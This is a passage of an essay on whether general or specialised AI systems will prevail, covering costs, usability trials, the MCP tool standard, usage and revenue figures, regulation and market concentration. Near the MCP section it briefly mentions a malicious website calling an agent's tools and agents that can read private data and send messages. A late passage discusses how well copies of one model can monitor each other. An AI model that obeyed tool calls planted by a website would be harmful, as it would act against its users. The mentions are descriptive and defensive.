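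Cheaper engineering also increases automation less than one might expect when work is fragmented. Svanberg and colleagues found that costs have to fall exponentially for the share of tasks worth automating to rise linearly. They expected the costs of data and engineering to fall less predictably than the cost of computing, and noted that whichever cost falls most slowly will determine the pace of automation.

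If a narrow system costs almost nothing to run, its break-even volume is its extra build and adoption cost divided by the general system's cost per use. If both fall by the same percentage, the volume doesn't change. Agents would therefore favour specialisation only if they cut the cost of building, testing and maintaining narrow systems faster than general prices fall, which is about 40% a year on Zhu's estimate and 80% a year on the estimates of Gundlach and colleagues. A higher running cost for the narrow system makes the requirement stricter, because the saving per use then shrinks by a larger percentage than the general system's price.

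## How much ease of use counts

Using a model takes effort as well as money. The 2020 forum post that proposed the cost comparison illustrated this with two commands that a programmer might write to translate a sentence. The command for GPT-3, `do_language_task`, takes a single piece of text, "Translate English to French:" followed by the sentence. The command for a specialised translation service, `translate`, takes the sentence and two set fields, `from="en"` and `to="fr"`.

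The post called the GPT-3 command more elegant, because a programmer can state any task in ordinary language instead of learning each service's commands. GPT-3 also accepts tasks for which nobody has built a service. So even if GPT-3 cost slightly more to produce than a suite of narrow systems, it could still be better value. Garfinkel replied that he had never considered user-friendliness as a factor and thought the point was right, at least for GPT-3.

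The argument is weaker for a programmer who needs only translation. They read the service's instructions and write the command once, and a program can then repeat it a million times. Fixed fields are also less ambiguous than plain language, because `to="fr"` can only mean French. Plain language saves more effort when the programmer would otherwise have to learn more services.

When a person uses the system at a screen, ease of use can matter much more than the price of the model. A clerk who costs $30 an hour costs 0.83 cents a second. At the median price of early 2026, a general model translates a letter for 0.15 cents, less than a fifth of the cost of one second of the clerk's time. Even a leading model, at an estimated 3.75 cents a letter, costs as much as four and a half seconds of the clerk's time. Whether the general or the narrow system saves more time depends on which part of the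 work is slowest.

### Finding a system and learning to use it

General systems have their clearest advantage before the work starts. Someone who already has a general assistant can use it right away, without having to find out that a narrow system exists and judge whether it is any good.

That judgement can be difficult. Symptom checkers, for example, are apps that ask about a person's symptoms and advise whether to seek care. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies of such advice. The apps were right in 11.5% to 90.0% of cases, language models in 57.8% to 76.0%, and people without help in 47.3% to 62.4%. The ranges come from different studies, so they are only roughly comparable. But they suggest that the best app beats a general model, and that someone who picks an app at random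 could do worse than with no help.

A firm can search once on behalf of all its clerks, so this advantage matters most to individuals and small firms. Collecting many narrow assistants in one place has not removed it. OpenAI's GPT store is a marketplace of customised versions of ChatGPT, and Narayanan and Kapur call it unsuccessful in *Up the Stack*, an essay on how AI companies might keep their customers. The store may have failed for other reasons, for instance because ordinary ChatGPT could already do most of what the customised versions did.

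A general system also saves learning time, at least for people whose work varies. Suppose a translation program takes a clerk ten minutes to learn and then saves four seconds on each letter. The clerk must translate 150 letters to recover the ten minutes, which takes three weeks at ten letters a day but more than twelve years at one a month.

### Stating the task

Asking questions in plain language can be much quicker than finding one's way around a website. In an experiment described in *Talk2X* (2025), people answered a set of questions using a website. Those with a chatbot took 790 seconds on average, and those with the website alone took 1,233. The chatbot served only that site, so the result is evidence for plain-language interfaces, which narrow systems can also have, and not for general systems.

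An open text box is harder to use when the task needs a careful description. In *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024), people asked an AI assistant for help with software. Only two of the 16 participants broke the task into steps in their request and got the output they wanted. One participant thought the assistant worked like a search engine. Participants called the guidelines for writing requests unnecessary because they found it faster to keep rewording their requests.

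Designers had similar trouble writing instructions for a language model in the experiment behind *Promptor* (2023). One complained that the same instructions could produce different results, and that finding a version that worked often took several attempts. *An Empirical Categorization of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2024) cites earlier research in which people who weren't AI experts were largely inefficient at getting models to do their tasks. Much of this evidence comes from small studies of models that developers have since replaced, and newer models may need less careful instructions. But *How to Ask the AI* (2026), a survey, still says that writing good instructions can challenge experienced users and that slight rewording can change the answer.

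A narrow system avoids much of this difficulty because its maker has already worked out what to ask. A translation program needs the text and two languages, and a refund form needs an order number. A clerk who translates letters every day can leave the languages set and paste in the next letter. A general system is easier when the request doesn't fit the form, as when the clerk wants only the second paragraph translated and the customer's name left out.

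Software can also help users without making them describe anything at length. *Beyond Chat and Clicks* (2026) tested a system that changes a program's live interface to guide people through a task. People finished significantly faster with this system than with a chat assistant. They completed every task correctly, compared with 91.7% with the chat assistant, though that difference could be due to chance. An AI agent working on its own completed 79.2% correctly.

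### Trials of chatbots and dedicated tools

People using a chatbot can do much worse than the model does alone. In 2025 Bean and colleagues ran a trial in which 1,298 members of the public in Britain read a medical scenario and had to work out what might be wrong and where to seek care. Some used one of three language models, and a control group used any source they liked. On their own, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right place to seek care in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and the right place to seek care in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group.

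The Oxford-led trial didn't include a dedicated tool, so it can't show whether one would have helped more. A German trial, reported in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025), compared ChatGPT with Ada, a symptom checker. It recruited 600 people without medical training in March 2024. Each read a real patient's description of symptoms and chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care, then saw advice from one of the two tools and chose again. Ada raised the share of correct choices from 53.2% to 64.5%. With ChatGPT, the share barely changed, from 54.8% to 54.2%.

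Most of the difference came from cases in which patients could safely have looked after themselves. Ada raised the share of these cases that people judged correctly from 13.1% to 36.9%, while ChatGPT lowered it from 16.3% to 8.1%. But the researchers entered the symptoms themselves and showed participants only the results, so the trial compared the advice from the two tools without testing how much effort it took to get that advice. It also used one of the best symptom checkers, which a person choosing alone might not have found.

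Google has run a trial that comes closer to isolating the interface. Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, randomly assigned American adults who were preparing for a doctor's appointment to a plain chatbot or a dedicated agent. Both ran on the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in the same app, and differed only in instructions that the user couldn't see. The agent's instructions took it through a fixed sequence:

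1. Ask about the visit, the symptoms and the relevant medical history.
2. Explain what is likely to happen at the appointment.
3. Answer general health questions.
4. Suggest questions and topics to raise with the doctor.
5. Keep an up-to-date summary to take along.

The analysis covers 802 people and 866 conversations. Three doctors, who didn't know how the study worked, rated a sample of completed conversations. Some participants also filled in a survey straight after their conversation. The table shows the percentage of conversations that received a good rating.

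| Measure | Who judged | Dedicated agent | Plain chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation was comprehensive | Doctors | 67.2% | 50.6% |
| Content suited the patient | Doctors | 98.9% | 90.4% |
| Advice was medically safe | Doctors | 93.7% | 96.4% |
| Felt prepared | Participants | 73.8% | 57.0% |
| Knew what to ask | Participants | 81.4% | 67.1% |
| Satisfied with the tool | Participants | 74.0% | 62.0% |

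Only the difference in safety was small enough to be due to chance. The study has several weaknesses. Participants returned surveys for only 460 of the 866 conversations. They were volunteers who already used Google's health app, and Google's parent company paid for the work. The plain chatbot was also narrower than ChatGPT, because its instructions limited it to health and barred it from giving medical advice. Two weeks later, only 59 of the people who answered a second survey had seen a doctor, too few to show whether the agent had improved their appointments.

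Tan and colleagues didn't train or modify a model, so the improvement came entirely from written instructions. This result supports dedicated interfaces much more than separately trained systems. A general assistant could load the same instructions whenever a patient mentions an appointment, and the patient would get a structured conversation without finding another app.

A dedicated design doesn't always help. *Comparing the Impact of Pedagogy-Informed Custom and General-Purpose GAI Chatbots* (2026) compared a chatbot designed around teaching methods, which students used for one science problem, with a general chatbot, which they used for another. Average scores were slightly higher with the custom chatbot on both problems (3.30 against 2.71, and 3.33 against 3.20), but the difference was not statistically significant. In all three of these comparisons the researchers supplied the dedicated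 tool, so the results leave out the effort of finding a tool and deciding whether to trust it, which is where a general system has its clearest advantage.

### Checking the result

Narrow systems' answers are easier to check than general systems' when they are tied to a fixed set of sources. Michigan Law (2025) describes a trial with 127 law students that compared Vincent, a tool that works from legal sources, with o1-preview, a general OpenAI model. Each student did two tasks with each system and two without AI. The tasks included writing to a client and drafting a contract.

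The two systems saved the students about the same amount of effort. According to *AI-Powered Lawyering*, productivity rose by 38% to 115% with Vincent and by 34% to 140% with o1-preview, with gains in five of the six tasks. The general model, o1-preview, improved the depth of the students' analysis but also introduced some invented facts or cases. Students using Vincent made about as many such errors as students working without AI. A lawyer who has to look up every case that o1-preview cites could lose much of the time it saved.

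The form of an answer can also make it easier to judge. Kopka and colleagues interviewed 24 people alongside their trial. Some liked that Ada estimated how many people out of 10 or 100 with such symptoms have a given condition, and they missed such figures in ChatGPT's answers. Others distrusted ChatGPT because they thought the information behind it was too general. These reasons explain why people trust or distrust a system, but a precise-looking number can still be wrong. In Google's trial, participants' ratings had no significant correlation with the doctors' ratings of the same conversations.

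Some work is hard to check whichever system does it. Narayanan and Kapur point out that much writing and judgement has no objective standard, so buyers rely on reputation, as they do with lawyers and consultants. A well-known general assistant may benefit from this as easily as a specialist supplier.

### Connecting and switching

Set fields suit other software as well as people. A program that sends letters to `translate` can expect only the translated text in return, but a general model might add a friendly introduction that ends up in the customer's letter. Developers can prevent this by requiring a fixed format, but they have to do it for each task.

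A firm with ten narrow systems has ten connections to maintain, ten logins and perhaps ten contracts. A general system needs fewer, and some firms already have one in their office software. Narayanan and Kapur give the examples of Microsoft's Copilot in Microsoft 365 and Google's Gemini in Google Workspace. Because the firm already pays for the office software, the AI seems to cost nothing extra, which makes it hard for a separate product to compete on price. For ordinary office work, a general system is therefore usually easier to connect, though a narrow system may be easier to build into an automated process.

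General assistants are easy to switch between at first, but this advantage shrinks with use. An occasional user can type the same plain-English request into a rival's chat window. Firms can also replace the underlying model at little cost, using software that sends requests to any supplier. But an assistant gradually accumulates a firm's documents, past conversations, custom instructions and working procedures. Employees get used to it and may lose some of their skill at working without it. Narayanan and Kapur expect AI companies to encourage this dependence, because competition would otherwise push the price of using models down towards the cost of running them.

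A narrow system can create the same dependence, but over a smaller part of the firm's work. A firm that leaves its translation supplier has to move a glossary and retrain a few clerks. If every department uses the same assistant, the firm has to move all of their work at once, so the breadth that makes a general system easy to adopt can also make it hard to leave.

### The work behind a simple screen

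A system can be easy to use because someone else does the difficult part. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (Hasan, Oettl and Samila, 2025) applies the computer scientist Larry Tesler's principle that every system has some complexity that designers can move but not remove. Tesler thought it was worth making mass-market software more complicated inside if this saved each of millions of users even a minute a day.

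One of their examples is Debrief, a tool for financial advisers at the bank Morgan Stanley. About forty seconds after a client meeting, an adviser can open a page and find a summary, a draft email and updated client records, which used to take thirty minutes to produce. The tool depends on data systems that satisfy regulators, procedures for controlling the model's risks, searchable document stores and specialists who oversee it all. Klarna, a payments company, reported that its customer-service chatbot handled 2.3 million conversations in a month, the work of 700 human agents. The chatbot also depended on back-end systems and compliance controls that customers never see.

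Hasan and colleagues offer these cases as illustrations and don't measure the cost of the hidden work, but a firm can estimate when such work is worthwhile with the same break-even reasoning as before. Suppose connecting an assistant to the firm's records costs $100,000 and saves a clerk five seconds, worth about 4.2 cents, on each letter. The firm would recover its money after 2.4 million letters, so a small firm would do better to let its clerks copy and paste.

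Both kinds of system need this work, but different people may pay for it. The supplier of a legal tool can prepare the sources and checks once and spread the expense over many law firms. A law firm that starts with a general assistant may have to prepare its own. An easy chat window therefore tends to make a general system's advantage look larger than it is in work where mistakes are serious. The effect is much smaller for someone who only wants help with an email.

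Hidden complexity can also reappear. Hasan and colleagues cite the software engineer Joel Spolsky, who argued that no simple interface completely hides the system beneath it. When an assistant gives a customer the wrong refund, the clerk can't tell from the chat window whether the model misread the request or the firm's records were out of date, so someone who understands the parts has to find out.

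### When the user is an AI agent

Much of the argument for plain language assumes that a person is using the system. An AI agent can fill in `from="en"` and `to="fr"` as easily as it can write a sentence, provided it can find the translation service and learn which fields it needs. The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is a shared standard for supplying that information. Anthropic released it in November 2024. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) and *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) describe how it works, which in outline is as follows:

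1. A supplier runs an MCP server, a program that lists its tools, with a name, a description and the required fields for each.
2. The application the person is using, called the host, connects to the server and receives the list.
3. The model chooses a tool and fills in the fields.
4. The server carries out the request and returns the result for the model to use.

Without a standard, developers have to connect every AI application to every tool separately, so ten applications and 200 tools could need 2,000 connections. With a standard, each application and each tool needs only one, or 210 in all. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Is Now Enterprise Infrastructure* (2026) reports that David Soria Parra, who helped create MCP, one such standard, argued at a conference that people adopted it because writing the same connections over and over was miserable.

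A shared standard makes narrow tools easier to adopt. It also lets different systems handle the two jobs in the forum post's example, understanding the request and translating the message. The clerk still benefits from a general system that understands "tell Herr Braun in German that we'll refund him on Friday", but that system can now pass the text to whichever translation service is better or cheaper. The ability to take instructions in plain language still favours using a general system as the front end, but no longer for the whole job.

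Having many tools recreates the problem of finding the right one. Applications commonly load every tool's description into the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* warns that a model with many tools can run out of room before it finishes its task. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, tool descriptions once filled 22% of a 200,000-token window. At the median price for input, reading those 44,000 tokens would cost 2.2 cents, about 15 times the price of having a general model translate the letter itself. Anthropic then added a search function that finds tools as the agent needs them, and Soria Parra said the share fell to almost nothing.

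Firms also have to decide which tools to trust. Uber has more than 10,000 internal services, and it built a central registry in which a language model writes the descriptions that agents read. Uber checks outside suppliers' servers much more strictly than its own. Amazon scans its agents for dangerous combinations, such as an agent that can read private data, receive text from strangers and send messages out. At the same conference, a security researcher showed that a malicious website could call tools on a visitor's computer in about three seconds. Registries and checks like these are also hidden integration work, which a firm with thousands of services can afford more easily than a small business can.

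The MCP standard is becoming easier to rely on. *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (McCaffrey, 2026) describes a July 2026 revision that tightened security and set a minimum of twelve months between deciding to retire a feature and removing it. Connections are also getting easier to build. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examined 177,436 publicly available MCP tools and found signs of AI assistance in 62% of the new servers published in February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025.

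However, agents don't necessarily use narrow tools when they have the choice. Stein distinguishes narrow-purpose tools, such as one that only transfers a cryptocurrency, from general-purpose tools, such as one that controls a web browser. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that let agents change things, rather than only read or analyse them, grew from 27% to 65% of use. General-purpose tools drove the increase. With a browser, an agent can work with almost any website, even one whose owner has never built a connector.

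This is weaker evidence against narrow systems than it looks. An agent that opens a translation website in its browser is using a general-purpose tool to reach a narrow service. Stein also measured use by counting downloads of public tools, which doesn't show whether agents called them. About 90% of the downloads were for software work. Soria Parra said much of the important use happens inside companies, where teams connect agents to customer records and internal documents through private servers. A count of public tools would not include that use.

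The July revision also covers how suppliers can show their own interactive screens inside an AI application. A translation company could use this to put two text boxes and a language menu in the chat window. A clerk could then type an unusual request or use the menu for fifty similar letters. The front end would still be valuable to whoever owns it. Narayanan and Kapur suggest that AI companies could lock customers in by controlling the layer where agents coordinate a firm's tools, but that open standards might keep this layer thin and easy to replace.

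## What buyers have adopted, and what it says about the structure of AI

Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reports that more than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week and more than 100 million customers pay for it, based on OpenAI's own figures from a press briefing in December 2026. These numbers suggest that buyers have already chosen general systems, but they don't show how many kinds of work people give ChatGPT, how often they do so, or how much they spend on it compared with other AI. Those three measures can give different answers, as they did in the invented economy of 104 tasks.

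### What people ask ChatGPT to do

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, used language models to sort one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and June 2025, so no person read the messages. Six of the seven researchers list OpenAI as an employer. The sample covers the free plan and the two personal subscriptions, Plus and Pro. It leaves out business plans, users under 18 and people who had told OpenAI not to train on their messages.

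Consumers sent ChatGPT 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, up from 451 million a year earlier. Messages about work more than tripled, to 716 million a day, but their share of the total fell from 47% to 27%.

Nearly 80% of conversations were about practical guidance, seeking information or writing. These categories are broad. Practical guidance runs from school tutoring to workout plans, and writing includes both drafting emails and translating them. Chatterji and colleagues also matched messages to a US government list of work activities, and found that getting information and solving problems were among the five most common activities in nearly every occupation. This fits Ngo's argument that most tasks call on the same few abilities, and one general system can serve this kind of demand.

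Specialised products already exist for some of this work. Writing made up 40% of work messages, and about two-thirds of all writing messages asked ChatGPT to edit, critique, translate or otherwise change the user's own text. If the same proportion holds at work, people sent about 190 million such messages a day for their jobs. The study can't show how many others used DeepL or a grammar checker instead.

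Programming accounted for only 4.2% of ChatGPT messages. An earlier study by Handa and colleagues found that it made up 33% of work-related conversations with Claude. The two percentages have different bases, but even if every programming message to ChatGPT was for work, programming would have been only about 15% of its work messages in June 2025. Two general systems with similar abilities can therefore do rather different work because they attract different customers.

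Web search is a rare case where a general system and a specialised rival can be compared by number of uses. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*, OpenAI claims that ChatGPT handles one search-like query for every five on Google. That would give ChatGPT about a sixth of the two products' combined total. But OpenAI has not explained which Google figure it used, or which countries and months it covered. Ahrefs, an outside company, used mid-2025 data to estimate ChatGPT's search volume at 12% of Google's.

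OpenAI reportedly counts each question that makes ChatGPT search the web. In each case, a general system uses a search tool. The chat window has replaced the search page for these users, but some form of search still happens behind it.

### Where the money goes

The ranking by revenue differs from the ranking by users. Mediasat reports that Anthropic took in $17 billion in its latest quarter from about 40 million customers, while OpenAI takes in about $10 billion a quarter. That is about $425 per paying customer for Anthropic and $100 for OpenAI. The companies may define customers differently, so these averages are only a rough guide.

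Anthropic's revenue comes mostly from charges that rise with use. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) summarises Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public. More than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year, up from about 950 a year earlier, and about 250 had spent at least $10 million. The five largest accounted for roughly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue of about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or some $8 billion.

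Much of the growth came from businesses that use Claude to write software and do office work, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). So programming is a small part of what consumers ask ChatGPT to do but a large part of what businesses pay for. Companies can face legal action over false statements in a prospectus, which makes it better evidence than a press briefing, but they still choose which flattering measures to include.

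One such measure is how much existing customers spend compared with a year before. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) puts it at about 900%, so customers who spent $100 a year ago now spend about $900. To count tasks, a forecaster would need to know whether spending rose because customers gave Claude many more kinds of work or because their agents used far more tokens on the same work.

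The revenue figures also can't show whether buyers chose general or narrow products. Suppose a law firm pays $100 for a legal tool, and the toolmaker pays Anthropic $20 of that to use Claude. The two companies' combined revenue is $120, although the law firm spent only $100. If we classify the tool by what a lawyer can ask it to do, all $100 went on a narrow system, but Anthropic's accounts would record only $20 of spending on a general model. Anthropic did not name its five largest customers, so outsiders can't tell how much of their $8 billion went into specialised products.

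Anthropic's accounts do show how far prices can exceed costs. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026, out of $16.3 billion in revenue. That left 85 cents of each dollar, up from 12 cents a year earlier. The 85 cents excludes the cost of training models, and subtracting commissions and marketing would reduce it to 66 cents.

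A margin this wide is a risk for anyone who builds a narrow system to avoid paying a general model's price. Suppose the general model charges 1 cent for a job that costs 0.15 cent to serve, and a narrow system does the job for 0.1 cent, saving 0.9 cent per use. If competition pushed the general model's price down to its serving cost, the saving would fall to 0.05 cent and the break-even volume would be 18 times as high.

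### Narrow systems that run unseen

People notice a chatbot because they have to ask it for something, but most of the narrow systems around them run without being asked. A clerk might ask an assistant ten questions in a day. That same day, a spam filter might sort a hundred of the clerk's emails, a bank might check the firm's card payments for fraud, and online shops might choose which products to display. A survey of the clerk's AI use would probably record only the ten questions.

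Including these systems in a count of uses could reverse the result. The modest chip in Svanberg and colleagues' computer vision study could classify nearly 14,000 images a second. Running all day, it would make about 1.2 billion classifications at a cost of about $8. Three such chips would make about 3.6 billion classifications a day, more than the 2.6 billion messages that consumers sent ChatGPT each day in June 2025. But a single classification is worth far less than most ChatGPT answers, so a useful comparison needs some measure of value as well as a count of uses.

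Firms' spending on narrow AI is also hard to see, because much of it is wages for their own engineers. *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026) uses job advertisements as a proxy. In a database covering an estimated 60% to 70% of American vacancies, the share of advertisements with terms linked to AI rose from about 0.5% in 2010 to more than 2.5% in 2025. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so the AI vacancies before then must mostly have been for work on narrower systems.

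This proxy has the opposite bias from a count of chatbot users. A bank that builds its own fraud detector has to hire people who know machine learning, while a firm that buys ChatGPT for its clerks may hire nobody. Firooz and colleagues, whose paper is an unfinished draft, also cite evidence that large firms are more likely to use AI to set prices and that firms that do so have grown faster. They put the share of American firms using AI at about 18%. This rate counts a shop with one chatbot subscription the same as a bank with a hundred fraud models.

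### Free and bundled use

About 92% of ChatGPT's weekly users don't pay for it. Their use shows that they find a general assistant worth using when it's free, but it's weak evidence about what they would choose if they had to pay its full cost. Anthropic also offers some free access to Claude, which Tom's Hardware estimates cost up to $640 million in the first half of 2026. That would be about a fifth of what Anthropic spent on running Claude for all users.

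Paying customers may not have chosen every product they receive. OpenAI sells agents called dots, which watch a person's email and calendar and act without being asked. Mediasat reports that dots are switched on by default for large organisations on the Enterprise plan, at no extra charge until 13 January 2027. A company that has dots in December 2026 may just not have switched them off. The number of companies that keep them once OpenAI starts charging would be better evidence of demand.

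Changes in what a company counts can also look like growth. In February 2026 OpenAI reported more than 50 million consumer subscribers and, separately, more than 9 million paying business users. IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026) explains that the newer figure of 100 million combines the two groups. The earlier combined total was about 59 million, so paying users rose by about 70% in ten months, whereas a comparison with consumer subscribers alone would suggest that they doubled. Business seats also overstate use, since an employer can pay for a clerk who never opens the program.

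### Restrictions as a cost of generality

Laws and safety precautions can make a system more expensive or take it off the market, and they affect general and narrow systems differently.

Some rules depend on a product's intended use, including the US Food and Drug Administration's rules for medical software. A company with one narrow product needs evidence only for that use, while the maker of a general assistant would need evidence for every medical use it wanted to advertise. If the maker advertises no medical uses, doctors may still consult the assistant, but a hospital that needs an approved product has to choose a different one.

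Approval doesn't guarantee that the narrow product gives better advice. Prof. Valmed, the certified system in the German breast cancer study, did much worse than ChatGPT, so a hospital limited to certified products in 2025 might have had to accept worse plans.

Other rules apply to a model whatever its use, such as Europe's extra duties on the makers of the largest general models. Compliance is mostly a fixed cost, which the maker can spread over billions of requests. Such costs favour large suppliers, as Hanson pointed out about firms in general. A small company that trains a modest translation model from scratch avoids these particular duties.

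Safety precautions may be more expensive for general systems because the precautions can apply to every request. A model that can translate a letter may also be able to help someone break into a computer network, so its supplier may screen all requests for signs of misuse. If screening cost 0.1 cent per request (an invented figure), it would add two-thirds to the 0.15-cent price of translating a letter with a median-priced model. A firm's own tuned model, including the cost of engineers, would then become cheaper at 65 million letters a year instead of 108 million. If the firm were instead comparing its own model with a leading one at 3.75 cents a letter, the change would be negligible.

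In that example, the restrictions on the general system's most dangerous ability also affect a harmless letter. Suppliers can often avoid this by restricting only one function. Until December 2026, for instance, Pro and business customers in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland could not use dots, although they could use the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI offers its payment service only to Plus and Pro subscribers in the United States, and users have to confirm every purchase. Neither limit affects a clerk who only wants a translation.

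A risk that comes from the model itself is harder to isolate. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. The delay holds back the model's improvements in translation and bookkeeping along with whatever raised the concerns. Customers can keep using the previous model, and would hardly notice the difference for routine letters. The delay mainly hurts people who need the hardest work done, and they rarely have a narrow system they could use instead.

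A supplier can also withdraw a model that its customers depend on. A firm that has downloaded and tuned an open model can usually keep running its own copy, though it then has to take its own precautions. A comparison of running costs leaves out the protection that narrow systems of this kind provide.

### Counting models, suppliers and agents

"One general system for nearly everything" could mean one model, one supplier or one agent, and the number of each can change independently. At the end of 2023, ChatGPT received 39% of spending on generative AI and Microsoft's products received another 30%, according to *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024). Both ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 models, so 69% of the market depended on one family of models sold by two companies. One supplier could also run many different systems. In a 2023 online discussion of Barnett's revision of Drexler, one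 reader recalled Drexler saying he could easily imagine the whole ecosystem of AI services on one floor of DeepMind's building.

Most of the discussion was about whether millions of copies of one model are one system or millions. Barnett had credited Drexler with predicting millions of AIs instead of a single huge one. A critic replied that nobody had ever doubted AI could be copied, and that the important question was whether the copies were different enough to disagree. According to the critic, copies of ChatGPT had the same knowledge and, apart from the effect of their instructions, the same values. An upgrade reached all of them at once, and they had no factions. The critic saw "three big labs with three big foundation models" instead of Drexler's many separate services.

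Barnett agreed that GPT-4 was more general and less modular than Drexler's report suggested, but denied that this made it unified. He argued that GPT-4 answered requests rather than pursuing long-term goals in cooperation with its other copies, which made it the kind of bounded service Drexler had described. Barnett also said that instructions can change a copy's values, and that human assistants are general too, yet human work is divided into specialised jobs. The critic thought companies sold chatbots instead of agents for business reasons, and that agents were coming.

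The critic was right about agents. Dots act without being prompted, browse the web on their own cloud computers, and can log in to a person's accounts with permission. Barnett's description of a service that waits for requests no longer fits OpenAI's main product. But dots weaken the critic's claim that the copies share everything. Each one draws on a particular person's email and calendar and works for that person. If a buyer's dot negotiated with a seller's dot, the two would have different information and opposing instructions, even if both ran on the same model.

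Four cases show how the three counts can diverge.

| Case | Models | Suppliers | Agents acting separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Microsoft's products, end of 2023 | One family | Two | Few, since a chatbot waits for its user |
| Dots, December 2026 | OpenAI's | One | Potentially more than 100 million |
| Drexler's services on one floor | Many | One | Few, if people make the decisions |
| Many firms tuning one open model | Many versions with a common origin | Many | As many as the firms deploy |

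The critic accepted that the last case would look somewhat like Drexler's world if it involved the largest models, but didn't expect it to happen. It had already begun among smaller open models in 2023. User numbers and revenue are poor evidence on this point because neither depends on how many tuned versions exist.

For safety, the number of separately developed models may matter more than the number of agents. Another participant in the discussion compared AI to large computer networks, which survive faults by having spare parts that are unlikely to fail together. Two agents that run on the same model may make the same mistake, so using one to check the other gives less protection than it seems to. A further participant proposed having models from different companies check each other's work, and had noticed that a fresh session of GPT-4 could recognise GPT-4's rule-breaking answers when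 it didn't see the prompt that had produced them. Copies with different information can therefore check each other to some extent, though they may still share blind spots from training.

### Whether a few suppliers will dominate

Korinek and Vipra expect the costs of general models to push the market towards a few suppliers. A supplier that has more customers and sells them more kinds of work can spread the cost of training over more sales. These savings could eventually tip the market, so that one supplier's lead keeps growing.

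That had not happened by the time they wrote. GPT-4 had a clear technical lead at the time of their first draft, in September 2023. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had models that beat the original GPT-4 on a leaderboard based on users' preferences. The top model had only a 55% chance of beating the second in a single comparison, and Elon Musk's company xAI had reached third place 17 months after its founding.

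Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, argue that competition will last. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two. If C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, the condition is

C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂), where Q₁ + Q₂ = Q

They give the example of a factory that could make all the ping-pong balls the world wants. A second factory would be a waste, and if the two competed on price, neither would recover what it cost to build. AI looks similar, because training a model is expensive and each answer is cheap to produce.

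Goldstein and Salib think the resemblance is misleading. Training the best model costs an enormous amount, but training one that matches it six months later costs far less. Companies such as DeepSeek do this regularly, and many of their models are free to download. Goldstein and Salib also doubt that a large user base gives a supplier a lasting advantage. Since late 2024, developers have improved models mainly by having them practise on problems with checkable answers, so well-designed practice problems now matter more than user data. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue with far fewer customers, which fits this view.

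Cheap imitation can lower the price of AI without removing the condition for a natural monopoly. Suppose a leader spends $1 billion on a model and a follower spends $100 million to match it six months later. Society would still save $100 million if only the leader trained one, so the condition holds. But the leader can't charge much for work that the follower's free model does equally well. This protects buyers most on routine jobs, which narrow systems usually do, and least on the hardest work, where the leader has no such rival for six months.

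Prices give the argument only mixed support. In 2024 Korinek and Vipra cited many observers who thought that leading laboratories barely covered the cost of running their models. Goldstein and Salib describe a possible future in which AI companies have huge revenues and very thin margins. But Anthropic's margin on serving customers rose from 12% to 85% within a year. A shortage of computing power may explain the rise, since Anthropic says it has too little to meet demand. Narayanan and Kapur expect such shortages to be temporary. Goldstein and Salib would not necessarily object to some market power, which they think can pay for innovation.

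The number of brands may also overstate how many suppliers are independent. Hindustan Times reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell computing power to Anthropic, resell Claude and compete with Anthropic, and that Amazon and Google have also invested in the company. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre graphics chips in early 2024. Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave chips and cloud computing out of their analysis, so a competitive market for models could still depend on a concentrated market for the equipment. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments for computing and other infrastructure at up to $807 billion, which few new companies could match.

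Concentration also affects who makes decisions. Korinek and Vipra warn that if AI comes to do most work, whoever controls a few models would gain political as well as economic power. Muppidi and Hirsch report that Anthropic's seven founders will hold 50.1% of the votes after the share sale.

None of this determines whether people will use general or narrow products. A dominant supplier could sell one assistant for everything or a thousand specialised tools. One participant in the 2023 discussion doubted that an AI company could develop products for ten thousand different uses without becoming unmanageably large. If that is right, other firms will find the uses and build the products, with a few companies supplying the models. Narayanan and Kapur point out that the model companies are already trying to move into products, which customers find harder to leave. In early 2026, ChatGPT brought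 in most of OpenAI's revenue, as it long had, while Anthropic still earned most of its revenue by selling access to models for other companies' software.

A firm that buys ten specialised tools from ten companies may have spread its risks less than it assumes. If eight of the tools run on Claude, a fault in Claude could affect all eight at once. To learn how exposed it is, the firm would have to ask each supplier which model it uses and what would happen if that model became unavailable.
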